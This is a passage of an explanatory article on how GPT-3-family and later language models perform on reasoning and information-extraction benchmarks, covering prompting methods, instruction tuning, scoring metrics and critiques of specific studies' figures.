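# Zero-shot performance of GPT-3-family models on reasoning, summarisation, translation and information extraction

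## The models, zero-shot prompting and the scores

GPT-3 is a large language model, a program that predicts how a text continues. The American company OpenAI introduced it in May 2020 and over the next three years trained a line of successors, up to gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind the ChatGPT of early 2023. Researchers tested these models on standard tasks in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. The tasks included drawing conclusions from statements, extracting names and facts from documents, summarising and translating. Many of the tests were zero-shot, meaning that the prompt (the text the model receives) described the task but contained no solved examples. Earlier systems needed thousands of labelled examples for each new task, so a model that worked from an instruction alone could avoid much of this labelling work. The measured performance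 of the GPT-3 family depended on the task, the model tested and, to a surprising degree, the scoring method.

### How a text predictor performs a task

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. It writes by picking a likely token, adding it to the end and repeating. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually come next in a huge body of text. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens of filtered web pages, books and Wikipedia.

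That training sets no explicit tasks, but ordinary text contains many passages that look like tasks, such as a question followed by its answer or an English sentence beside its French version. When a prompt contains the words "Translate English to French" and an English sentence, a likely continuation is the French translation. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the method as generating text conditional on a prefix, which contains the task description, any solved examples and the new input. Brown and colleagues called this in-context learning, and it leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

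Here is one small job in the three forms that matter for the tests:

| Use | What the model receives | Extra training for this task |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Translate English to French. The bridge is old => | None |
| Few-shot | Translate English to French. The shop is open => Le magasin est ouvert. The road is long => La route est longue. The bridge is old => | None |
| Fine-tuned | The bridge is old => | Thousands of English–French pairs, which change the parameters |

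In the few-shot setting, Brown and colleagues usually gave GPT-3 10 to 100 examples, as many as fitted into its limit of 2,048 tokens. They also tested it with a single example (one-shot). For multiple-choice questions, they attached each option to the question and took the one to which the model gave the highest probability, usually after correcting for length, so the model did not have to write an answer.

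"Zero-shot" describes the prompt, not what the model saw in training. A model may learn the task when it reads the prompt, or it may recognise a pattern that it saw many times in training. Brown and colleagues left that question open in their definitions, and a zero-shot score alone does not show which happened.

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, by Kojima, Gu and colleagues, allows a rough comparison of zero-shot prompting, few-shot prompting and fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. As one would expect, the later model text-davinci-002 scored higher with eight solved examples (15.6%) than with a plain zero-shot prompt (10.4%), and a fine-tuned GPT-3 scored higher still (33%). But adding "Let's think step by step" to the zero-shot prompt raised text-davinci-002's score from 10.4% to 40.7%, above the fine-tuned model's, so a zero-shot score depends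 on the prompt as well as the model.

### What the GPT-3 paper set out to show

Brown and colleagues tested the hypothesis that in-context learning, which had given poor results in smaller models, would improve as models grew. They trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and ran them on more than two dozen datasets with no examples, one example and several. Part of their motive was practical, since nobody can collect a large labelled dataset for every task. They also pointed out that people can usually do a new language task from a short instruction or a couple of examples.

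The headline results were few-shot, as the title suggests. Brown and colleagues wrote that they highlighted those results because many came close to the best fine-tuned models. The zero-shot figures were often a good deal lower:

| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 60.5 |
| WebQuestions (general knowledge) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 44.7 |
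| CoQA (questions in a conversation about a text) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a paragraph) | 59.5 | 65.4 | 69.8 | 93.0 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 23.6 | 34.3 | 36.5 | 89.1 |

The first two rows show the percentage of correct answers, and the other three show F1, which is defined below. For the two general-knowledge tests, the fine-tuned model, like GPT-3, had no access to documents.

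The tests in the first two rows both measure factual knowledge. With no examples, GPT-3 beat the fine-tuned system on one and fell 30 points short on the other, WebQuestions. Its WebQuestions score nearly tripled when it was given examples, so the model evidently held much of the information already. Brown and colleagues suggested that the questions, or the style of answer they required, were unlike GPT-3's training text. Examples do not always help, however. On LAMBADA, where the task is to supply the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 76.2% with no examples to 72.5% with one, then rose to 86.4% with several.

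Brown and colleagues conceded that the zero-shot setting can be "unfairly hard", because an instruction may leave the expected format unclear even to a person. They also thought that one-shot, and sometimes zero-shot, tests were the fairest comparison with people. Both points seem right, but they are in tension, because a low zero-shot score can mean that the model lacks the skill or only that the prompt did not make the form of the answer clear.

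### Instruction tuning and the GPT-3 lineage

The original GPT-3, which OpenAI sold as davinci, was hard to instruct. In *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that when they removed the closing word "Answer" from their zero-shot prompts, davinci seldom produced a usable answer on most of the datasets they tried.

A text predictor treats an instruction as more text to continue. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) presented InstructGPT, a set of retrained models, as the remedy. Its example prompt was a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 continued with similar requests to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution, while InstructGPT began to explain that people went to the moon. Jan Leike of OpenAI told Axios, in *An AI to follow instructions*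 (2022), that GPT-3 was guessing at a pattern, as if the prompt were text on a random web page.

This further training on instructions is instruction tuning. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, did it in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
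2. Contractors ranked several model outputs for the same prompt, over about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which output they would prefer.
3. The language model wrote responses to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model towards higher scores.

The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The contractors preferred the full-sized InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt.

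Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and 45.6% of those in the ranking data asked the model to generate text. Summarisation made up 4.2% and extraction 1.9%. The training lowered scores on some standard tests, including SQuAD, DROP and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an "alignment tax" and removed much of it by mixing some of the original text prediction back into the third step. They also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions. The contractors chose InstructGPT's output over a common baseline 73.4% of the time, and the output of the FLAN and T0 versions less than 30% of the time. Users can therefore prefer a model that scores no better, or even worse, on a benchmark.

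The studies from 2022 and 2023 mostly used models from the list below. The list gives each model's ancestry as Ye and colleagues reconstructed it from OpenAI's documentation.

| Model | Built on | Training added | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | – | Text prediction only | 2020 |
| text-davinci-001 | davinci | Supervised fine-tuning on instructions (FeedME) | Default in OpenAI's programming interface from January 2022 |
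| code-davinci-002 | A descendant of GPT-3 | Prediction of text and billions of lines of public source code | March 2022 |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 | Supervised fine-tuning on instructions (FeedME) | March 2022 |
| text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-002 | Reinforcement learning from human feedback (PPO) | November 2022 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | text-davinci-003 | Optimisation for chat | March 2023 |

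OpenAI calls everything from code-davinci-002 onwards GPT-3.5. It presented the two 002 models together as its latest text and code models, in a release that the forum post *Edit, Insert, and Completions in GPT-3* dates to 15 March 2022. According to Willison (2023), the last model in the table cost a tenth as much as text-davinci-003, which partly explains why so many 2023 studies used it.

FeedME, short for "Feedback Made Easy", is supervised fine-tuning on responses that people wrote and on model outputs that contractors rated seven out of seven. For most of 2022, hardly anybody outside OpenAI knew of it, and many people mistakenly assumed that text-davinci-002 was the RLHF model of the InstructGPT paper. Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), which analysed that model's odd habits, originally blamed RLHF in its title. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* corrected this and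 cited a footnote in OpenAI's announcement, which said that the models on sale used a "similar but slightly different" method that a later publication would describe. Researchers therefore cited the InstructGPT paper for text-davinci-001 and 002, although it describes the training of a different model.

In late 2022, OpenAI published an index of its models that clarified their names but did not explain how the basic training of GPT-3.5 differed from that of GPT-3. OpenAI has also not disclosed the size of gpt-3.5-turbo. Ye and colleagues speculated that a smaller size might explain why it did worse than text-davinci-003 on a few tasks, such as reading comprehension. Leike said only that the highly rated outputs in the FeedME data came from a mix of previously trained models.

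Ye and colleagues could not find a list of the tasks in the instruction data, the gap in the documentation that most complicates zero-shot testing. If the contractors' demonstrations included a few hundred examples of name extraction, for instance, then a test of text-davinci-002 on that task is zero-shot only in the sense that the prompt contains no examples.

Researchers also cannot easily go back and check, because OpenAI has set end dates for access to the models. *GPT-4 API general availability* set 4 January 2024 for davinci and the three text-davinci models, and the *Deprecation notice* that OpenAI sent to developers in 2026 set 23 October 2026 for the last version of gpt-3.5-turbo.

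### Accuracy, F1 and ROUGE

For questions with one right answer the usual score is accuracy:

accuracy = number of correct answers ÷ number of questions

An accuracy figure means little without the chance level, which is the score expected from guessing. With *k* equally common options, the chance level is 1/*k*, so it is 50% for yes-or-no questions and 33.3% for questions with three options. If the options are not equally common, always choosing the most common one scores higher than 1/*k*. For example, when 60% of the right answers are "yes", always answering "yes" scores 60%.

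On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3's few-shot accuracy was 49.4%, about what random guessing would give. On ANLI, a three-option test of whether one sentence follows from another, every smaller version of GPT-3 scored about 33%, which is also chance level.

Small test sets make scores noisier. If the true accuracy is *p* and the test has *n* questions, the standard deviation of the score is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*). For guessing among three options on 1,500 questions, this is 1.2 percentage points, the figure Brown and colleagues reported for the third round of ANLI. Ye and colleagues ran davinci and code-davinci-002 on only 100 items per dataset, where the standard deviation can reach 5 points, so small differences involving those two models are unreliable.

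Accuracy does not suit a task like finding all the names in a document, because there is no fixed list of questions. There researchers compare what the model returns with what human annotators marked, using two quantities:

precision = correct items returned ÷ all items returned

recall = correct items returned ÷ all items the annotators marked

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

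If annotators marked 10 names and a model returns 8, of which 6 are right, precision is 0.75 (6 of 8) and recall is 0.60 (6 of 10). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, here 0.67, and it is closer to the lower value than the ordinary average is. A program that returned 100 phrases, including all 10 names, would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.1. The ordinary average would be 0.55, but F1 would be 0.18. For question answering, as in the CoQA, SQuAD and DROP figures above, researchers apply the same formula to the words that the model's answer shares with a reference answer.

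ROUGE carries this idea over to summaries. It counts the word sequences that a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. For sequences of *n* words:

ROUGE-*n* recall = shared *n*-word sequences ÷ *n*-word sequences in the reference

ROUGE-*n* precision = shared *n*-word sequences ÷ *n*-word sequences in the model's summary

A word sequence that occurs twice in one text and once in the other counts as shared once. Papers usually combine precision and recall into an F1 score and report it for single words (ROUGE-1) and pairs of consecutive words (ROUGE-2). They often add ROUGE-L, which uses the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed.

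If the reference summary is "the council closed the bridge", the summary "officials shut the crossing" gets a ROUGE-1 of 0.22 and a ROUGE-2 of 0 because it shares only one word with the reference, although it means much the same. "The council opened the bridge" says the opposite but gets 0.80 and 0.50. Scores are partly less extreme for real summaries, which are longer, but ROUGE still measures shared wording rather than whether a summary is true.

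### Why researchers compared the models with fine-tuned ones

In 2020 fine-tuned models held the best results on most of these tests, so they were the obvious models to beat. Comparing against them also showed how much performance someone would lose by just writing an instruction instead of collecting labelled examples and training a model.

Fine-tuned models have an advantage over zero-shot models in this comparison because they normally learn from the training portion of the same dataset that supplies the test questions. They learn both the task and the annotators' habits, such as whether "the" belongs to a name or how long a summary should be. A zero-shot model has to match those conventions using only the instruction. Brown and colleagues made the related criticism that a fine-tuned model can exploit accidental regularities in a narrow dataset, so that its score exaggerates its real skill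 at the task.

Whether GPT-3 looks better or worse than fine-tuning also depends on which fine-tuned model a study picks. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tasks, few-shot GPT-3 averaged 71.8. That was 2.8 points above fine-tuned BERT-Large, an older and far smaller model that had been the standard baseline, but 17.2 points below the best fine-tuned system.

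## Logical reasoning, tested with right-or-wrong questions

Logical reasoning is the easiest of the four kinds of task to score, because the usual test questions have one right answer and measuring accuracy needs no human judge. Interpreting the score is harder, because accuracy measures only the model's answers, and a model can pick the right option for a bad reason or reason sensibly and still pick the wrong one.

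### "Let's think step by step"

The sentence with which Kojima and colleagues raised text-davinci-002's score on school arithmetic is only half of their method, which runs the model twice:

1. The first prompt contains the question, followed by "Let's think step by step." The model continues with a chain of thought, meaning intermediate reasoning that it writes before the answer. In one example, Joe throws 25 punches a minute in a fight of five three-minute rounds. The model wrote that he throws 25 punches in one minute, 75 in three minutes and 375 in five rounds.
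2. The second prompt repeats the question and the reasoning and adds the start of a sentence, such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The model completes it with "375". For a five-option question, the sentence starts "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is".

A simple program then picks out the first number or capital letter. In the plain zero-shot prompt that Kojima and colleagues used for comparison, the closing phrase came directly after the question. Some scores depend heavily on that phrase's wording.

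The method probably helps because a language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. A model that has to answer at once must fit all the work into very few tokens. If it writes out the steps, the intermediate results stay in the text and it can build on them. In one question, half of a juggler's 16 balls are golf balls, half of those are blue, and the model has to work out how many blue golf balls there are. With the plain prompt, GPT-3 answered that there were 8 blue golf balls, which is the result of the first halving. With the longer prompt, it wrote that there were 8 golf balls, halved that number and got 4.

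These are some of text-davinci-002's scores, in per cent:

| Test | What it asks for | Plain zero-shot | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Arithmetic in several steps | 10.4 | 40.7 |
| MultiArith | Arithmetic in several steps | 17.7 | 78.7 |
| Date Understanding | A date worked out from a description | 49.3 | 67.5 |
| Tracking Shuffled Objects | Where three objects end up after a series of swaps | 31.3 | 52.4 |
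| AddSub | Easier arithmetic, without several steps | 72.2 | 69.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 68.8 | 64.6 |

The longer prompt raised scores on tasks where the answer depends on intermediate results. On Tracking Shuffled Objects, the plain prompt did no better than random guessing among three objects, while the longer prompt did clearly better. AddSub and CommonsenseQA require fewer intermediate steps, and the extra reasoning slightly lowered scores on both.

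Some of the harm on CommonsenseQA comes from the test itself. One question asks where a well-used toy car is likely to be. The model reasoned that a toy car is likely to be in a child's room and that a child's room is likely to be in a house, so it chose "house". Nothing in that reasoning is false, but the reference answer was "child's room", which the model had chosen with the plain prompt. In another case, the model named three options instead of one.

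The sentence made little difference on the smaller versions of GPT-3. text-davinci-002 scored higher when the prompt instead contained eight hand-written worked solutions, reaching 48.7% on GSM8K and 93.0% on MultiArith, but the general-purpose sentence produced about four fifths of the same gain.

### Exam questions written for people

Shuffled objects and dates are short, artificial puzzles. *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Ability of ChatGPT and GPT-4* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2023) uses harder questions, mostly from real exams. The LogiQA 2.0 questions come from the Chinese civil service examination, in Chinese and in English translation. The ReClor questions come from graduate admission tests, chiefly the American Law School Admission Test (LSAT).

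One of their questions presents this argument. Crimes with guns are more likely than other crimes to end in homicide, but most of them do not, so the law need not treat the illegal use of guns as a specially serious offence. The task is to find the option with the same flaw. Two of the four options come close:

- Option A: obese people are more likely to get heart disease, but only a small part of China's population is obese, so doctors need not stress the risk.
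- Option B: promiscuous sex carries a higher risk of AIDS, but only a small proportion of the people who practise it are infected, so prevention campaigns need not stress the harm.

The answer is B. Like the original, it dismisses an increased risk because the harm doesn't occur for most of the people or acts that carry the risk. Option A instead relies on the small size of the group at risk.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. ChatGPT is gpt-3.5-turbo in its version of March 2023, and RoBERTa-base is the fine-tuned model.

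| Test | Questions | Options | RoBERTa-base | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA 2.0 (English) | 1,572 | 4 | 48.8 | 52.4 | 72.3 | 86 |
| ReClor | 500 | 4 | 55.0 | 57.4 | 87.2 | 63 |
| Newer civil service questions | 1,354 | 4 | 33.2 | 38.4 | 58.5 | 83 |
| AR-LSAT | 230 | 5 | 23.1 | 20.4 | 33.5 | 56 |

GPT-4 scored well above ChatGPT on all four tests, and on ReClor it beat the average person by 24 points. GPT-4 also scored above the human average on the LSAT in *AGIEval* (2023), a collection of official admission and qualification exams.

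AR-LSAT consists of the LSAT's "analytical reasoning" problems, often called logic games. Each passage introduces some people or things and gives rules for ordering, grouping or assigning them, for instance that one speaker must come before another. The test-taker works out which arrangements the rules allow.

ChatGPT's score of 20.4% on these problems is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. With five options per question, a guesser would get 20% right on average, or 46 of the 230 questions, and ChatGPT got about 47. The standard deviation of a guesser's score is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 230), or 2.6 percentage points, so about 95% of guessers would score between 15% and 25%. RoBERTa-base's score is also in this range. The test therefore gives no evidence that ChatGPT has any skill at these problems, though it doesn't prove that ChatGPT was guessing, since its true accuracy could be as high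 as about 25%.

GPT-4's score of 33.5% is five standard deviations above the 20% expected from guessing, which is far too much to be luck. But when Liu and colleagues typed 104 of the questions into GPT-4's chat window, it answered only 19 (18%) correctly. Whether GPT-4 beat guessing therefore depended on how they ran the test.

The study was not strictly zero-shot, because every prompt contained one solved example to keep the answers in the right format. The fine-tuned baseline, RoBERTa-base, was also weak. It is a 2019 model with about 125 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as GPT-3. ChatGPT beat it on ReClor by 2.4 points, which is within sampling error for 500 questions. The results show that a general model could match a small specialised one on exam questions, but not how it compares with a good specialised one.

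Liu and colleagues also contradict their own table in places. Their text says ChatGPT scored below RoBERTa-base on the newer exam questions, but the table shows it 5 points ahead. ChatGPT's score on LogiQA 2.0 is 53.37% in the text and 52.37% in the table. A later passage says both GPT models beat RoBERTa-base on AR-LSAT, although ChatGPT scored below it. The figures above follow the table.

### The drop on newer questions

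The newer questions come from civil service exams held from 2022 onwards. ChatGPT scored 13.9 points lower on them than on the older LogiQA questions, and GPT-4 scored 13.8 points lower. Liu and colleagues concluded that both models struggle with new and unfamiliar data. One possible cause of the lower scores is that the models had memorised the older questions.

However, the RoBERTa-base baseline fell by 15.5 points on the newer questions, slightly more than either GPT model, while the human average fell by only 3. The larger drop was therefore not specific to the GPT family. The newer exams may differ in style from the older ones, which would hurt a fine-tuned model too.

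AR-LSAT is an even poorer guide to the effect of novelty, although Liu and colleagues grouped it with the newer questions. *AR-LSAT* (2021) introduced the dataset two years earlier and found it very challenging for the language models of that time. ReClor and AR-LSAT both draw on the LSAT, but ReClor's problems involve finding the flaw or the missing assumption in a paragraph of argument, while AR-LSAT's logic games require keeping track of many possible arrangements at once. This difference seems to explain the gap between GPT-4's 87.2% on ReClor and 33.5% on AR-LSAT better than the age of the questions does.

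Liu and colleagues also tried "Let's think step by step" with GPT-4, on 112 of the newer questions. Correct answers rose from 54 to 61, a gain of about 6 percentage points. This is plausible given Kojima and colleagues' results, but 112 questions are too few to confirm it.

### Does the second sentence follow from the first?

The same study tested natural language inference, in which the model reads two statements and decides whether the second follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Guessing at random among the three options gives about 33% accuracy.

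| Test | Focus | RoBERTa-base | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConTRoL | Reasoning across longer passages | 48.8 | 58.5 | 56.4 |
| ConjNLI | "And", "or", "neither … nor" | 38.9 | 47.0 | 72.7 |
| MED | Swapping general and specific terms | 46.8 | 55.0 | 89.4 |
| HELP | Swapping general and specific terms | 39.5 | 42.1 | 46.0 |
| TaxiNLI | Mixed, drawn from MNLI | 49.9 | 57.3 | 60.1 |
| MNLI | General inference | 90.0 | 55.4 | 64.1 |

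People averaged between 81% and 98% on these tests, far above ChatGPT. On MNLI, the most established of the tests, ChatGPT also scored 35 points below the small fine-tuned model.

Part of this gap has little to do with logic. MED and HELP both test the kind of inference that lets you conclude "every poodle barks" from "every dog barks", but not "some poodle barks" from "some dog barks". GPT-4 scored 89.4% on MED and 46.0% on HELP. Since both test the same kind of inference, something about the sentences, the labels or the format must account for much of the difference. Liu and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 did not reliably answer with one of the three labels, even when the prompt listed them.

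Some of the labels are debatable. In one TaxiNLI item, the first speaker says a jury "may or may not see it that way", and the second statement is that the jury would probably pick up on it. The reference label is contradiction, but a careful reader could well choose neutral. Fine-tuned models have an advantage on such items because they have learned the annotators' habits.

The baseline, RoBERTa-base, scored 90.0% on MNLI but only 49.9% on TaxiNLI. The two scores should be similar, because TaxiNLI consists of MNLI items with extra annotations. This discrepancy makes ChatGPT's apparent win on TaxiNLI hard to trust.

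### Deduction in invented worlds

Exam questions test reading skill and general knowledge as well as logic. To test logic separately, Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, built PrOntoQA, a set of questions generated by a program from small invented worlds. In one example, Fae is a cat, cats are carnivores and carnivores are not herbivorous. The text also includes irrelevant facts, such as that carnivores are mammals. The model has to say whether the statement "Fae is not herbivorous" is true or false.

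Each question needs only one rule of logic, modus ponens: if all cats are carnivores and Fae is a cat, then Fae is a carnivore. Saparov and He varied three things:

- the length of the proof, which was one, three or five steps
- the order of the facts, which either matched the order of the proof or reversed it
- the content, which was true of the real world, false (as in "all mammals are cats") or about made-up things such as a "wumpus"

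Saparov and He ran 48 experiments of 400 questions each on GPT-3 models. The sentences in the questions are so regular that a program can turn the model's chain of thought back into formal logic and check every step. Every prompt contained eight solved examples with their reasoning, so this was a few-shot test.

Only text-davinci-002 did better than chance. It handled one-step and three-step proofs well, but its performance fell to chance on five-step proofs with made-up content and the facts in reverse order. Even so, 93.2% of its steps on five-step questions with made-up content followed strictly from what came before, and 5.9% were invalid.

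The model usually went wrong by taking a valid step that was not needed for the proof. Having established that Fae is a carnivore, it might correctly conclude that Fae is a mammal, which does not help to show that Fae is not herbivorous. The further the model followed such a path, the less likely it was to return to the proof. Saparov and He called this a failure of planning. It fits the way a language model generates text, since it has to write the next sentence without first trying out where each option leads.

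The model did much better when the content agreed with the real world, and five-step proofs were then no harder for it than three-step ones. It could skip steps because it had already learned that cats are animals. An exam question about familiar things is therefore a less pure test of reasoning than a question about invented creatures such as wumpuses.

### What a correct answer shows

An accuracy clearly above chance shows that the model's choices carry some information about the right answers. It does not show where that information comes from. As a rough start, suppose that a model knows the answer to a share *s* of the questions and guesses the rest among *k* options. Then

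accuracy = *s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*

In *DivLogicEval*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured GPT-3.5 (gpt-3.5-turbo) at 51.9% on LogiQA 2.0 and 57.3% on ReClor. With four options per question, the LogiQA 2.0 score gives *s* = 0.36, as if the model could answer about a third of the questions and guessed the rest. The ReClor score gives *s* = 0.43.

A stricter measure used by Chung and colleagues provides a check on this estimate. They asked each question four times, rotating the options so that the right one appeared once in each position, and gave credit only if the model was right all four times. A model that could reliably answer 36% of the questions would score at least 36%. GPT-3.5 scored 15.9% on LogiQA 2.0 and 32.1% on ReClor. More than half of the LogiQA questions it had seemed able to answer reliably therefore depended on the order of the options or on chance in a single run.

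In a second experiment, Chung and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to answer without any logical reasoning. Its accuracy rose on both exam-based tests, from 57.3% to 59.8% on ReClor and from 51.9% to 53.2% on LogiQA 2.0, though gains of that size could be noise. They took this as a sign that performance on these tests depends heavily on common sense and background knowledge. The evidence is suggestive at best, because nobody can tell whether a model follows an instruction not to reason. Still, if careful deduction had been producing the right answers, one would have expected accuracy to fall.

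Saparov and He's data support a more favourable view of accuracy. In their 48 experiments, the share of correct answers closely tracked the share of valid proofs when they allowed the model to skip steps. They had added distracting facts to stop the model from finding the answer by a shortcut. A correct answer is therefore decent evidence of correct reasoning if the test's designers have blocked such shortcuts, but weak evidence otherwise.

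Wrong answers also need careful interpretation. GPT-4 answered the gun-crime question twice. In a new conversation, it chose B and explained the flaw correctly. In a longer conversation, it chose A and gave an equally fluent explanation that confused the share of the population at risk with the share of risky cases that end badly. A study that scored only one of these conversations would have recorded either full understanding or none.

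### Reasoning models, 2025 and 2026

Developers have since trained reasoning models, largely through reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before they answer, so users no longer have to ask for one.

On argument questions like those in ReClor, such models make very few mistakes. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight of them the April 2025 LSAT, which came out after their training data ended. The prompt was zero-shot and contained little beyond the question. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking answered all 77 questions correctly, and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 each missed one. On 1,037 older questions, five of the six large models scored above 97%. In early 2023, GPT-3.5 scored at the 40th percentile of human test-takers on the LSAT.

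Kimi K2 Thinking's perfect score of 77 out of 77 involved some luck. It answered 97.2% of the older questions correctly, and a model with that accuracy would get all 77 right about one time in nine. It missed one question with a second prompt and three with a third. Its high accuracy overall was not luck, however, and was far above that of any GPT-3-family model.

Ku also shuffled the options. On the older questions this changed the large models' accuracy by at most 0.3 points, so they showed almost none of the sensitivity to option order that Chung and colleagues found in GPT-3.5. Switching off the reasoning phase lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 98.8% to 95.5% and Claude Opus 4's from 97.9% to 95.4%. Reasoning before answering evidently helps, but most of the progress since 2023 remains without it. A long chain of thought is also not enough by itself, since a small model trained to imitate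 DeepSeek-R1's reasoning wrote chains in the same form and got only 56.7%.

These results are hard to reconcile with the model report *Thomson* (2026), which says the best models still struggle with ReClor. GPT-4 had already scored 87.2% on it in 2023. Ku's exams contained no logic games, however, so they do not update the AR-LSAT result.

A broader exam collection leaves more room at the top. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models*, assembled LogiEval, with 6,235 questions from seven kinds of exam. (The 2023 study by Liu, Ning and colleagues used the same name for a different collection.) Seven reasoning models from early 2025 all scored between 78.7% and 81.4% overall, but their results varied a good deal by type of question:

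| Type of question | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing an argument | 81.2 | 89.9 |
| Textual entailment | 75.2 | 83.8 |
| Family relationships | 58.2 | 74.9 |
| Syllogisms (a conclusion from general statements) | 51.9 | 73.5 |

Most of the models beat the human average of 85.2% on argument analysis. The paper calls the lowest syllogism scores near-random for five-option questions, but guessing would give 20%. Entailment questions make up more than half of LogiEval and lower the overall score, and their labels can be debatable, as the 2023 tests showed.

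Liu, Ding and colleagues then collected 1,617 questions that a small model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, had repeatedly got wrong. They called this set LogiEval-Hard and concluded that it exposes basic weaknesses in all current models. Their table gives a score for only one larger model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which got 38.0%. By their figures, the set makes up a quarter of the whole collection but contains roughly 1,000 of that model's 1,200 or so errors, so some of the questions must be hard for models in general. But a set chosen for one model's failures will also include any questions whose reference answers are wrong, and better reasoning cannot raise the score on those.

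Chung and colleagues tried to keep knowledge out of the test. Their DivLogicEval joins unrelated everyday sentences with "if", "and" and "or", so that the content gives no hint of the answer. Four graduate students averaged 86.7% on a sample of 60 questions. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 51.3%, but on only 40 questions, so the uncertainty is about 15 points either way. Every other model scored below 36%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and given what Ku found for their successors, the scores should not be taken as the limit of current models.

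In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) also test a very simple kind of logic, but with longer problems. They describe a queue of 4 to 1,024 people through statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob", in random order, and then ask whether one named person is in front of another. Each question has a second version in which some statements are reworded in the form "Bob is behind Amy". The facts and the answer stay the same, so a model that has mastered the rule should get both versions right.

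Models that answered with little or no reasoning were unreliable on long queues. With 1,024 people in the queue, GPT-4.1 got 77.5% of the original questions right, against 50% for guessing, but got both versions right only 56.8% of the time. Changing "in front of" and "behind" to "left" and "right" lowered its average accuracy over all lengths from 93.1% to 70.9%. Jiang and Zhai also tried chains of if-then rules between made-up words, which are closer to PrOntoQA. With 32 rules, all eight models tested, including GPT-5 at its minimal reasoning setting, were within four points of chance on the original wording.

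Reasoning removed most of the failures on the queue problem. With its reasoning effort set to high, GPT-5.4 averaged 99.9% on the original questions and 99.4% on the reworded ones for queues of up to 1,024 people. With 2,048 people, it got 94.0% of the originals right but only 65.0% of the reworded versions. Jiang and Zhai changed their method of rewording for the longest queues, so length may not be the only cause of the drop. The question is always about the two people at the ends of the queue, so a single sentence that mentions one of them can be enough to answer it. Even a near-perfect score therefore does not show that a model followed the whole chain.

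## Information extraction, tested against human-marked text

Information extraction turns text into entries that could go into a database, such as names, facts about them and events. The model has to decide which words matter, where each phrase begins and ends, and how to label it. Measured by F1, the usual score, ChatGPT was moderately good at finding names and poor at finding relations and events, but part of the shortfall comes from how researchers mark and match the answers.

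### One sentence, three tasks

Take the sentence "On Monday the University of Leeds hired Ana Ruiz, a chemist from northern Spain who had worked for Bayer."

- **Named entity recognition** finds the names and gives each a type. The University of Leeds and Bayer are organisations, Ana Ruiz is a person and Spain is a location.
- **Relation extraction** finds stated links between names and writes them as triples: (Ana Ruiz, works for, University of Leeds) and (Ana Ruiz, comes from, Spain).
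- **Event extraction** finds the word that signals an event (the trigger), the type of event and its participants or circumstances (the arguments). Here the trigger is "hired", the type is the start of a job, and the arguments are the employer, the employee and the time.

Even this sentence leaves open whether "Northern" belongs to the place name and whether "works for" covers the past job at Bayer. Annotators settle such questions in guidelines that can run to several pages, but a zero-shot prompt often contains only a list of type names.

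### Exact and lenient matching

Suppose annotators marked the four names above and a model returned three: "the University of Leeds", "Ana Ruiz" and "northern Spain", each with the right type. Under exact matching, an item counts only if its type and both its boundaries are right.

| Matching rule | Correct items | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0.29 |
| Near misses accepted | 3 | 3/3 | 3/4 | 0.86 |

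The matching rule alone makes the score three times as high. It matters even more for relations, because a triple counts only if the relation and both names are right. If the model returned both triples with its own versions of the names, it would score 0 under exact matching and 1 under lenient matching.

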